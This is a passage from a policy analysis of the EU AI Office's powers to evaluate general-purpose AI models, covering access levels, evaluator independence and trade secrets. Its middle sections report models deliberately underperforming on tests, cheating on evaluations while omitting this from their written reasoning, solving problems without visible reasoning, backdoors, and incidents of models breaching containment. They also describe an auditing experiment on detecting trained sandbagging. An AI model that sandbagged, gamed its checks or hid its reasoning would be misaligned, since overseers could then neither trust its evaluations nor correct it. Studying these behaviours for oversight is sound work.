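| System state | Inspect and modify | Inspect and modify "during interaction with the model" |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
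| Speed | In a "timely and effective manner" | "Without undue delay" and within the time limit |

The industry associations won some clearer wording but lost on the main point, since the list still includes every kind of access they opposed. AI & Partners had criticised employee-level access as a standard that varies between providers, and proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The Commission chose the looser word "appropriate". It dealt with the variation by no longer treating employee-level access as an upper limit, so a company that gives its own staff little access cannot use this to restrict the Commission's access. The Commission also did not adopt BSA's request for a compulsory structured dialogue before every access decision.

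The change on logging is small but useful to providers. A provider may have to switch off its logging tools for the evaluation but does not have to remove them, so it can switch them on again afterwards.

### No power to enter the provider's premises

Article 92 does not let the Commission enter a provider's premises to inspect a model. Access to hosting infrastructure comes closest, but the provider grants it after receiving a decision that explains what the Commission wants and why. A decision could set conditions under which evaluators work in the provider's offices, and a provider that wants to keep its model weights on its own systems might prefer this. Officials still cannot arrive unannounced, search the offices, seal a server room or question engineers on the spot.

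The Commission has inspection powers in other fields. Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs competition cases, its officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. With a judge's permission, they can also search private homes. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission similar powers over the largest platforms and search engines, including the power to demand explanations of their algorithms. National market surveillance authorities, which check products ranging from toys to AI systems, can inspect without notice under Regulation 2019/1020.

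A new Article 75a, added by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the AI Office carry out inspections, but only for the AI systems it supervises under the amended Article 75, not for models. The Office's officials may enter the company's premises, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

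The member states added the detailed inspection powers during negotiations in the Council. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the powers as comparable to those in competition law. Lawmakers could have extended them to general-purpose models in the same amendment but left Article 92 unchanged.

The two sets of powers overlap because most frontier developers also sell a chatbot built on their own model. ChatGPT is an AI system, so the Office could inspect OpenAI's European offices to check whether it complies with the rules for systems. Officials might come across documents about the underlying model, and Article 75a lets the Office use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole.

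However, the Office could not safely use a chatbot inspection as a pretext for examining the underlying model. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two decisions to inspect the German railway company. Those decisions relied on documents that officials had found during an earlier inspection, after the Commission had told them about a suspicion which that inspection did not cover. The same reasoning would probably apply to an inspection that was officially about ChatGPT but really about the model behind it. The Office also has few reasons to inspect systems for now, as the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

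Article 75a covers only premises in the EU. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amending law states that the Office may not avoid limits like this by relying on the more general powers of market surveillance authorities. An inspector therefore cannot enter an office in San Francisco, nor could a competition inspector. An access decision under Article 92 applies more widely, because it obliges the provider to give access to the model wherever the servers are.

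The missing power therefore matters less for American developers, whose main offices are beyond the reach of EU inspectors, than for a company like Mistral, which is headquartered in Paris. For all of them, though, the Commission loses the element of surprise, because a provider that receives an access decision has time to prepare. The Commission also depends on that provider to connect it to the right model.

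## What an evaluator can learn from each level of access

The Commission may demand only access that is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the access it can justify depends on what each level reveals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change all of the internals. The paper relies on what companies and evaluators have published, so some evaluators may have had deeper access than it records.

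The table divides these levels further and orders them from least to most intrusive. The rows on source code and hosting are inferences, because Charnock and colleagues don't define a separate level for either.

| Form of access | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs through an API | That the model has a dangerous ability, if it shows it in a test | Whether a failed test means that the model lacks the ability | Little that customers cannot already see |
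| Visible reasoning | Why the model failed or refused | Any reasoning the model does without writing it down | Text that a rival could use to train its own model |
| Version without safety training | What the model can do once its safeguards are gone | How hard it is to get past the safeguards | A tool that is dangerous in the wrong hands |
| Fine-tuning | What the model can do after a little more training | Whether the training uncovered an ability or taught it | Ways to strip out the safeguards |
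| Weights and activations | Whether the internals contain signs of something absent from the outputs | What those signs mean | The trained model itself if a copy leaves the company, and otherwise clues to its design |
| Source code | How the company trained, tested and filtered the model | What the model learned, and whether this code is the code in use | Years of engineering work |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which version customers get, and how well the company guards it | What the model can do | Security measures, and possibly customers' data |

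### Answers through an API

Success in an API test is strong evidence that a model has an ability. If it breaks into a test network, it can do so, whatever its provider has written. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. If a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a criminal who could try 1,000 times might then succeed 30 times. This estimate also applies only to the way the evaluator set the task. Charnock and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can efficiently cover everything a user might type, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill at drawing out the model's abilities. They add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

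Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in a study of cheating that models sometimes search online for existing solutions or try to find the software that scores them. Evaluators who see only the final score could mistake this for skill, so they need a full record of what the model did. AISI reviews its own published capability tests by hand.

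Some APIs can also report log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a dangerous short answer, an evaluator could read that probability from a single reply instead of making the about 3,000 attempts needed to be fairly sure of seeing the answer once. Charnock and colleagues count this as grey-box access because it reveals more than ordinary answers do. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

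### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but providers often hide the full text from customers. An evaluator who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model could not solve a problem, refused to, or underperformed on purpose.

This evidence is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving model were found to be weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models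 was about six minutes.

The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can do substantial work that no reader of its reasoning would see, though it does not show that the model conceals anything. An evaluator can measure this for other models without special access. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar test of 14 models on 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and tool use. The researchers made each model answer immediately and compared the tasks it solved with the time people need for them. They describe such tests as cheap to run and want AI companies to track the results.

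Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it may leave out what matters. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models in AISI's study often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. A passage in which a model plans to fail a test is strong evidence that it underperformed, but the absence of such a passage is weaker evidence that it did not than it was in 2025.

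### Versions without safety training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate filters on inputs and outputs. Both can hide what a model is able to do, so evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, with the filters turned off.

AISI's recent cybersecurity tests used this kind of access. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated computer network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI cautions that these results do not show how the public versions, which have the safeguards on, would perform.

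The Office would need to test both the unrestricted and the public version of a model, as Uuk argued. Testing the unrestricted version shows how much damage could follow if somebody stole the model or got past its safeguards, while testing the public version shows how well those safeguards work.

According to the copy of the Code of Practice's safety chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories already promise to give independent evaluators free access, after a model's release, to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also supply the reasoning of both versions where it is available. Models that are about as safe as one the company has already assessed are exempt.

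Access to the unrestricted version of a model reveals few trade secrets, but Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use it to help carry out a cyberattack.

### Fine-tuning

Evaluators who fine-tune a model on their own examples can better estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, especially if customers can also fine-tune the model or download its weights.

Fine-tuning can also reveal a model's hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic tested this. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform in certain tests. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had made them. For the first 160 working hours, the second team could study the models' answers and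 internal activity but could not train them. At the end of this stage, it had identified one of the underperformers, missed the other and wrongly suspected all three normal models.

The second team then had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correctly solved example restored the full performance of both underperforming models, and the team found the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes also improved the honest models, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

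Fine-tuning is therefore much better at showing a regulator whether a model is dangerous than whether earlier tests were misleading. If a model becomes dangerous after training on one example, the danger is real whether or not the model was hiding the ability, because an attacker could supply the example too. To show that earlier tests were misleading, the Office has to rule out that its own training taught the model the skill. The experiment also shows how easily investigators could accuse an honest provider.

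The results may not carry over to frontier models. The first team was trying to fool the second, which probably made detection harder than it would be with a model that had learned to underperform by accident. But underperformance that a team has trained into a model may be easier to undo than underperformance that develops on its own. The experiment also involved few models and only one team of investigators.

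### Weights and activations

A model's weights are billions of numbers, and an evaluator can learn almost nothing by reading them. Evaluators learn more from activations, the values the model computes from those weights as it processes an input. For example, they can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in the activations that tend to accompany deception.

Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, because it allows every test that the other levels allow and several more. In research on models with published weights, white-box methods have uncovered dangerous abilities that tests of inputs and outputs missed. But they report that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so its value for the models that matter most to the Office was unproven in January 2026.

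In the AISI experiment, probes correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models when the investigators' other evidence was contradictory. They also raised false alarms because the first team had given some models odd but harmless habits. The investigators found the results hard to trust. A signal from a probe would be a good reason for the Office to test further, but a weak basis for a finding against a company.

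Evaluators can do all of this on the provider's servers, through a special API or at its premises. This greatly reduces the risk of theft, but someone who sees enough of a model's internal values may still be able to reconstruct parts of it. Unlike remote access, a copy of the weights would let the Office repeat its tests years later on exactly the same model, but the Office would have to guard that copy under the duties described in "The duty to protect business secrets".

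### Source code and hosting infrastructure

BSA argued that access to source code has no added value, and this is right for most questions about what a model can do. Training code describes how a model learns but not what it has learned, which an evaluator can find out faster by testing the model.

Source code is more useful for checking a company's written claims about its work. It could show whether the company removed certain material from the training data, as its documentation claims, or whether a fault in its testing software counted correct answers as failures. It could also contain a rule that sends some accounts to a different version of the model. An evaluator may have to compare the code with what is running on the company's servers, because the code alone cannot prove that the company uses it.

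An evaluator needs access to the hosting infrastructure to check that the weights serving customers match those the Office tested, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. This is the most direct way to address the worry that a provider might connect evaluators to a better-behaved model. Infrastructure access also lets the Office see who can reach the weights and how the company would notice a theft, which is relevant to the duty in Article 55 to protect the model. However, it reveals the company's defences, and on shared servers it might reveal other people's data.

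### Time and background information

Evaluators learn less from access to a model when they have too little time to use it. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, evaluators mostly run tests they already have. They cannot design new ones for the model or find out whether a failure came from the model or from their own software.

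Evaluators also need to know what the company has already found. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but an evaluator cannot check it. Full internal reports would show which version of the model the company tested, how much effort it put into testing, and whether its statement left out unfavorable results.

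The Office is better placed than these evaluators in both respects. It can demand the internal reports under Article 91, and when it evaluates a model already on the market, it does not have to stop by a release date.

Time, information and depth of access can partly make up for one another. Log-probabilities, for instance, give precise results from fewer tests, which helps when time is short. But Charnock and colleagues do not regard the three as full substitutes. Even an evaluator who has read everything about the training data may find a backdoor very hard to detect through black-box tests.

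### An example: a report that understates a danger

Suppose a provider states in its model report that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. Security researchers tell the Office that they have seen it do so. The Office obtains the provider's test records, which show only failed attempts, and decides to evaluate the model itself.

The Office first uses an API to have the public version of the model attempt 50 simulated attacks. If the model breaks in several times and the Office confirms from the records that it did not cheat, the Office can prove without seeing the weights that the report understated the model's ability.

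If all 50 attacks fail, the Office learns much less. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused or underperformed on purpose, a filter may have blocked it, or the Office may have given it poor tools or too little time. Even if none of these problems interfered, 50 failures are compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%.

The Office could then ask for the version without safeguards and for its full reasoning. If this version breaks in, the model has the ability and the safeguards were hiding it. The provider's report may still be accurate if the provider tested the public version and said so, but not if it claimed to have measured the model's underlying ability. If the version without safeguards also fails, its reasoning may show why. For example, the model may have lacked a tool, or it may have worked out the right next step but not taken it.

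If the failures still look suspicious, the Office could fine-tune the model on a few solved examples from similar networks. A sudden jump in performance would show that the model needs little training to display the ability. To test whether the model already had the ability, the Office could fine-tune a weaker model, known to lack the skill, on the same examples. If both improve by a similar amount, the training probably taught them the skill. If only the suspect model improves sharply, a hidden ability becomes the more likely explanation, and probes of the model's activations could provide further evidence for it.

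The Office would have little reason to look at source code or servers in this case unless the model behaved differently for evaluators than for ordinary customers. If the model failed at every stage, the Office could reasonably accept the provider's report, although no number of failed tests can prove that a model lacks an ability.

### Whether API access is enough

BSA argued that the Office's objectives "can be fully achieved" through controlled API access, joint testing or secure environments. Uuk argued that API tests alone cannot identify some systemic risks.

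Much of this disagreement comes from the word "API". If it means the access an ordinary customer gets, the industry's claim is wrong. Such access can prove that a model is dangerous, but it gives little assurance that a model is safe, which the Office will often need. The industry's own commitments also suggest that evaluators need more than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises an appendix to the Code on the access that outside evaluators should have before release. Its examples include activations, written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards.

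The claim is much stronger if "API" means any controlled connection to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Through such a connection, evaluators can use unrestricted versions of the model, fine-tune it and apply many tools for studying its activations. Charnock and colleagues, who favour deeper access, consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" for frontier companies and unlikely to create serious security risks.

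Uuk's main evidence is METR's warning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because METR repeated the warning in its report on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, even though anyone can download the weights of the main models in that report. METR's tests did not use the weights, so their availability did not solve the problem. Evaluators need working methods as well as access, and the AISI experiment suggests that these methods are still immature.

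CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response* (2026) treats deeper access as a last resort. That order suits the example above, where each step depended on the result of the one before, but it would cause problems as a fixed rule. Each new access decision takes time and gives the provider another hint of what the Office suspects. The Office also cannot answer some questions through an API at all, such as whether customers get the version it tested.

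If the Office suspects that a model has a dangerous ability, it could most easily defend a decision requesting, from the start, access to the unrestricted version and its full reasoning, and permission to fine-tune it, all on the provider's own servers. A demand for a copy of the weights would be harder to justify, since evaluators can run nearly all the same tests without one.

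## Who carries out the evaluation

Evaluators have to decide which abilities to test, how hard to push a model and when to stop. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that these decisions also shape developers' own safety tests, and that developers do not have to disclose them. The Commission's evaluators will face the same decisions, so a provider has good reason to care who they are.

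Article 92(2) of the AI Act does not specify when the Commission should appoint independent experts instead of using AI Office staff. Nothing prevents a mixed team, in which an outside biologist might write the test questions and officials run them. Staff have no other clients, and using them limits the number of people who see the model. Experts can supply skills that the Office needs for only a few weeks. They can also come from any country, whereas the posts advertised in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) are open only to EU citizens.

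### Three routes to appointment

The European Commission's implementing regulation makes a public call for expressions of interest the standard way to select experts. The Commission can use a call to set up a standing list and later appoint experts from it without a new selection procedure. A list would save time after a serious incident, when the Office may want to start testing within days.

The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. They have already been through a public selection, and the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page gives their names, biographies and declarations of interest. The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, and its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The Commission lists 13 members under countries outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, so it can appoint people from the panel whom it could not hire as staff.

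The third route is public procurement, in which the Commission buys an evaluation as a service. This suits organisations with their own software and teams of testers better than it suits individual professors.

### The independence test

Experts must meet the criteria that the AI Act sets for members of the scientific panel, including relevant expertise and independence from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Article 3 of the implementing regulation lists what the Commission must consider when it assesses independence:

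- any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- any contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

Experts must also declare their interests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out the panel's rules, requires them to declare anything that could compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, including the circumstances of close family members. For example, an expert whose husband owns shares in an AI developer would have to declare those shares.

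Experts must be independent, but none of the listed facts automatically excludes anyone. The Commission could appoint an expert who did a small job for another developer eight months earlier. It would find it much harder to defend appointing someone who had worked for the company under evaluation or its closest rival. The Commission can also look back further than a year, because of the words "at least".

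The Commission seems to have widened the test after the consultation. PPC Land's account of the March draft mentions contracts with "the provider" but not earlier appointments by the Commission. An expert who earns much of their income from such appointments might hesitate to disappoint the Commission, although repeated appointments also give evaluators experience.

### Objecting to an expert

CCIA Europe complained in its response to the draft that providers had no formal way to object to an expert. It argued that a provider may know things the Commission does not, such as an expert's ties to a competitor or involvement in past litigation. The final regulation lets providers submit "reasoned observations" if they think an appointed expert does not meet the criteria.

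This right is limited because the evaluation can continue while the Commission considers the observations, and the regulation does not specify when the Commission must tell the provider who the experts are. A provider could therefore learn of an expert's conflict of interest only after that expert has seen its model.

The Commission may end an appointment on three grounds:

- a material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence;
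- the expert fails to maintain adequate measures to protect confidential information;
- the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The last ground sets a very high standard. A signed contract with a rival might meet it, but a series of hostile remarks about the company almost certainly would not. The grounds are also poorly suited to an old conflict that comes to light after the appointment. The expert's circumstances have not changed, so the provider may have to meet the higher standard of proof. Under general principles of EU administrative law, the Commission could probably still withdraw an appointment obtained through a false declaration. A provider challenging a later fine in court could also argue that the evaluation behind it was not impartial.

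### One expert and several rivals

CCIA Europe also objected that the same expert could evaluate several competing providers. It warned that the expert might accidentally leak trade secrets, or give every company the same advice and leave them all with the same weaknesses. The final regulation does not prevent one expert from evaluating competing providers.

The seriousness of the risk of leaks depends on what the expert can access. Testing two chatbots through their APIs teaches an expert little that customers could not learn. Experts have a duty of secrecy, but one who reads the training code of two rivals cannot forget the first company's methods while studying the second's.

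A complete ban on experts evaluating more than one developer's models would make evaluations worse. There are few evaluators, and the Office can compare models reliably only if evaluators test them in the same way. A ban would also leave some risk of leaks, because the Office's own staff see several companies' secrets too. A narrower rule could bar an expert who has studied one developer's code or training methods from studying a direct competitor's for a fixed period. The Commission could write this rule into experts' terms of appointment.

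The regulation also does not restrict where experts work afterwards. Uuk had asked for a ban on experts joining or forming other ties with providers for 12 months after an appointment, so that they would not write favourable assessments in the hope of a job. The ban would also have reduced the risk of leaks that worries CCIA Europe. The regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts who read confidential documents on behalf of an accused provider. They must inform the Commission if they take a job with that provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation.

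### Panel members as evaluators

CCIA Europe opposed appointing evaluators directly from the scientific panel because one of the panel's main tasks is to alert the Office to systemic risks, so the same people could raise a concern and then test whether it was justified. The association also argued that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations. This second argument is weak because the panel's experts may conduct evaluations under Article 92, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) notes.

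The concern about neutrality is more substantial. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions when the Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they changed as a result. If the Office later evaluates one of these companies' models, some of the best-qualified candidates to carry out the evaluation will have helped write the questions that led to it.

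A scientist who has publicly warned about a model has some interest in an evaluation that confirms the warning. That alone does not make the scientist biased. A qualified alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, and the Commission, not the evaluator, decides whether a provider has broken the law.

The panel's rules on conflicts require the Commission to assess whether appointing a member as an evaluator would affect the member's current work for the panel. If it would, another member takes over the panel work and the first carries out the evaluation. This protects the panel's advice, but it does not protect the provider from an evaluator who has already worked on the alert or the questions. The Commission could avoid most of that problem by choosing members who had worked on neither, though only a few of the 60 will be specialists in any one risk.

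### Medicines, food and the shortage of experts

Uuk, by contrast, criticized the draft as weaker than the rules of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Its rules also cover consultancy and advisory roles, even unpaid ones. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over the previous five years, including investments and research funding. Both agencies publish the declarations.

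The draft for AI evaluators covered formal contracts but not research funding, free computing power or seats on advisory boards, all of which AI developers provide to researchers. Even so, Uuk did not want the Commission to copy the rules for medicines immediately, because very few people are qualified and experience at a developer can make someone a better evaluator. He proposed that until 2 August 2028 experts could come straight from a provider if they had no current ties to one. After that date, a conflict of interest involving any provider within the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. A tie between one and three years old would count only if it was to the company under evaluation, and even then would not necessarily exclude the expert.

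The scientific panel illustrates the shortage. Its members include Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. A strict three-year rule could exclude many people with this experience. It would also favour people whose direct knowledge of frontier development is out of date, because the models of three years ago were far weaker than today's.

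The Commission adopted Uuk's requests for declarations of interest and for a power to dismiss experts, though it did not make dismissal compulsory. Declarations should also reveal research funding and similar ties. But the regulation does not require the Commission to publish the declarations of evaluators outside the panel, and it sets no fixed exclusion periods or transitional phase. The Commission can therefore appoint people with recent industry experience, as Uuk wanted for the first two years, but it does not have to become stricter later.

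### The Office's own staff

Before the enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. According to Agence Europe, over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit at 36 people in late July. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the New York Times counted about 40 in September. These small differences may come from turnover or different ways of counting.

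The safety unit works with the regulation and compliance unit. Together they had 71 people when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in these units during 2027, if the budget allows. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 110 people. That is well short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for 2030, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the two units.

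Only some of the new staff will test models, because the Commission is also recruiting lawyers, paralegals and people to manage its correspondence with providers. The technical roles include specialists in model evaluation, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and the security of model weights. The Office will need the security specialists if it ever holds a copy of a provider's weights.

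The new contracts run for one year initially and six at most, so the Office will regularly lose people who know several developers' secrets. Pay makes them harder to keep. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) reported advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Some candidates took other jobs during the months-long selection process.

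AISI, the British institute, shows that a government can hire faster. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities. However, it has no AI law to enforce, so it can spend more of its time on research and testing.

### Contracts for outside help

The Office also buys technical work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for help monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

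A consortium led by FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will deliver threat models (descriptions of how an attacker might use AI to cause harm), benchmarks for those scenarios, and assessments of frontier models. Within the consortium, SecureBio will develop the biological tests. It previously won a US government contract for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, which helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, is developing risk models and evaluations for risks to society.

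The implementing regulation does not specify whether its independence test covers these contractors. The test applies to experts whom the Commission appoints to carry out an evaluation under Article 92. A contractor that designs a benchmark for officials to run may not be such an expert, although its choice of questions and pass marks could decide the result. EU procurement law has its own rules on conflicts of interest, but a provider would then have no right under Article 3 to submit observations about the contractor.

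These roles can overlap closely. Adam Gleave, one of FAR.AI's founders, sits on the scientific panel, so the Commission could appoint him directly to evaluate a model with tests that FAR.AI had built. He would know the tests very well but would be poorly placed to notice their flaws.

### Rules for evaluators hired by providers

The Office is also working on qualification rules for the evaluators whom providers hire to test models with systemic risk. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the Office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

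The invitation to that workshop, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), excluded the requirements for panel members and for experts appointed by the Commission. The scores will therefore not bind the Commission when it chooses its own evaluators. But if it appointed someone who was rated insufficiently independent under its own system, the provider would have a strong basis for its observations.

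A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who have long-term access to a company similar to an employee's. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November mentions cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as possible safeguards. The implementing regulation does not include either safeguard for the Commission's own experts.

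As outside testing grows, more evaluators will gain experience, but the Commission may also find it harder to use them. Every contract with a provider counts against an evaluator's independence for at least a year, even if the Commission wants to test a different company's model.

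## The duty to protect business secrets

Officials, outside experts and contractors see confidential material when they check a provider's models, and the EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires them to keep it confidential. The article binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. That last phrase is broad enough to include members of the scientific panel and contractors such as FAR.AI, whom the independence test may not cover. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, confidentiality should help authorities in Brussels and the member states trust one another and cooperate.

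Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, a year earlier than the enforcement powers, so it also covers what providers told the Office during the year of informal talks.

### What Article 78 requires

Article 78 protects intellectual property and "confidential business information or trade secrets, including source code". Source code is only an example, so the duty also covers model weights that are trade secrets, although the article does not mention them. The article also protects investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. These interests can keep a document confidential even when the provider no longer cares whether it is published. For example, a record of how a withdrawn model helped to design a pathogen may have no commercial value but would still be dangerous to publish.

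Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems "and" for exercising their powers. If "and" means that the data must be necessary for both purposes, the Office could hardly ask a model provider about copyright, which has little to do with the risk posed by a system. A court would more likely treat them as separate purposes, either of which can justify a request.

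Article 78(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. If the Commission copies a model's weights for an evaluation, it must delete the copy when that purpose ends, and could not keep it in case it is useful for comparison with a later model. But if the evaluation leads to a fine, the Commission will need its evidence until the courts finish with the case, which can take many years. Article 78 gives the provider no right to check that the Commission has deleted anything.

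Article 78 is less explicit than Regulation 1/2003 about reuse inside the Commission. Regulation 1/2003 lets competition officials use the information they collect only for the purpose for which they acquired it, and Article 78 contains no equivalent sentence. A provider could argue that the deletion rule implies the same limit, since data that must be deleted when its purpose ends should not be reused by another department. The question matters because the Commission also enforces competition law against some of the same companies.

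### Officials and experts after they leave

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials and other staff to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The ban applies "even after their duties have ceased", which is important for the AI Office because its new contracts last six years at most. Under the EU's Staff Regulations, officials must also report any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their recent work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions.

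Breaches of these rules can be hard to prove. A former official who advises a new employer against an approach that failed at a rival may leave no evidence, and may not remember where the idea came from.

The European Commission's implementing regulation extends the duty of professional secrecy in Article 339 to the independent experts the Commission appoints for evaluations. These experts must also promise to preserve the confidentiality and integrity of sensitive information and to keep it available to the Commission. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have security protocols or access to those of another party. A professor without a secure laboratory could therefore work in the Commission's facilities. Experts must maintain appropriate protocols throughout their appointment.

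CCIA Europe had complained that the draft required the Commission only to "take into account" whether an expert had security protocols. It wanted the protocols to be mandatory and verified, and asked for strict rules on deleting data. The final text requires the Commission to "take into account and assess" the protocols, but still sets no minimum standard. The association got more of what it wanted on deletion, because the regulation applies Article 78(2) to experts, who must also secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it.

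### What counts as a trade secret

The AI Act does not define a trade secret, so lawyers turn to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. Its definition has three conditions:

- people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

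The weights of a closed model meet these conditions easily. Only the developer has them, rivals would pay a great deal for them, and the developer restricts access to them. Published weights fail the first condition. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) cites the legal scholar Tanya Aplin's view that trade secrets law presupposes information that is structured, identifiable and generated by humans. This casts some doubt on protection for weights, because a training process generates them. But the Directive's definition does not mention human authorship, and a file of weights is easy to identify, so a court would probably protect it.

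Source code usually mixes secret and public parts. For example, a developer's training program may rely on open-source libraries that anyone can download. A secret arrangement of public parts can still qualify as a trade secret, because the definition covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components.

Training data is the hardest case. Margoni and King argue that large collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, are too public and too loosely bounded to be trade secrets. They consider the instructions for selecting the data a better candidate, since a rival who knows which sources a developer used still cannot tell how it filtered and weighted them. Specialised private collections, such as medical images labelled by doctors or logs of users' conversations, can also qualify. A provider that marks its entire training corpus as secret is therefore probably claiming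 too much. National courts routinely reject vague trade secret claims, such as those covering "all company information".

A method for testing models can have commercial value because rivals do not know it. An internal test result showing that a model helps people make weapons is embarrassing for the provider, but it is less obvious that keeping it secret gives it commercial value. The Directive's preamble describes commercial value broadly. Information has it if unlawful disclosure would be likely to harm the owner's business or financial interests, so even a damaging result could qualify.

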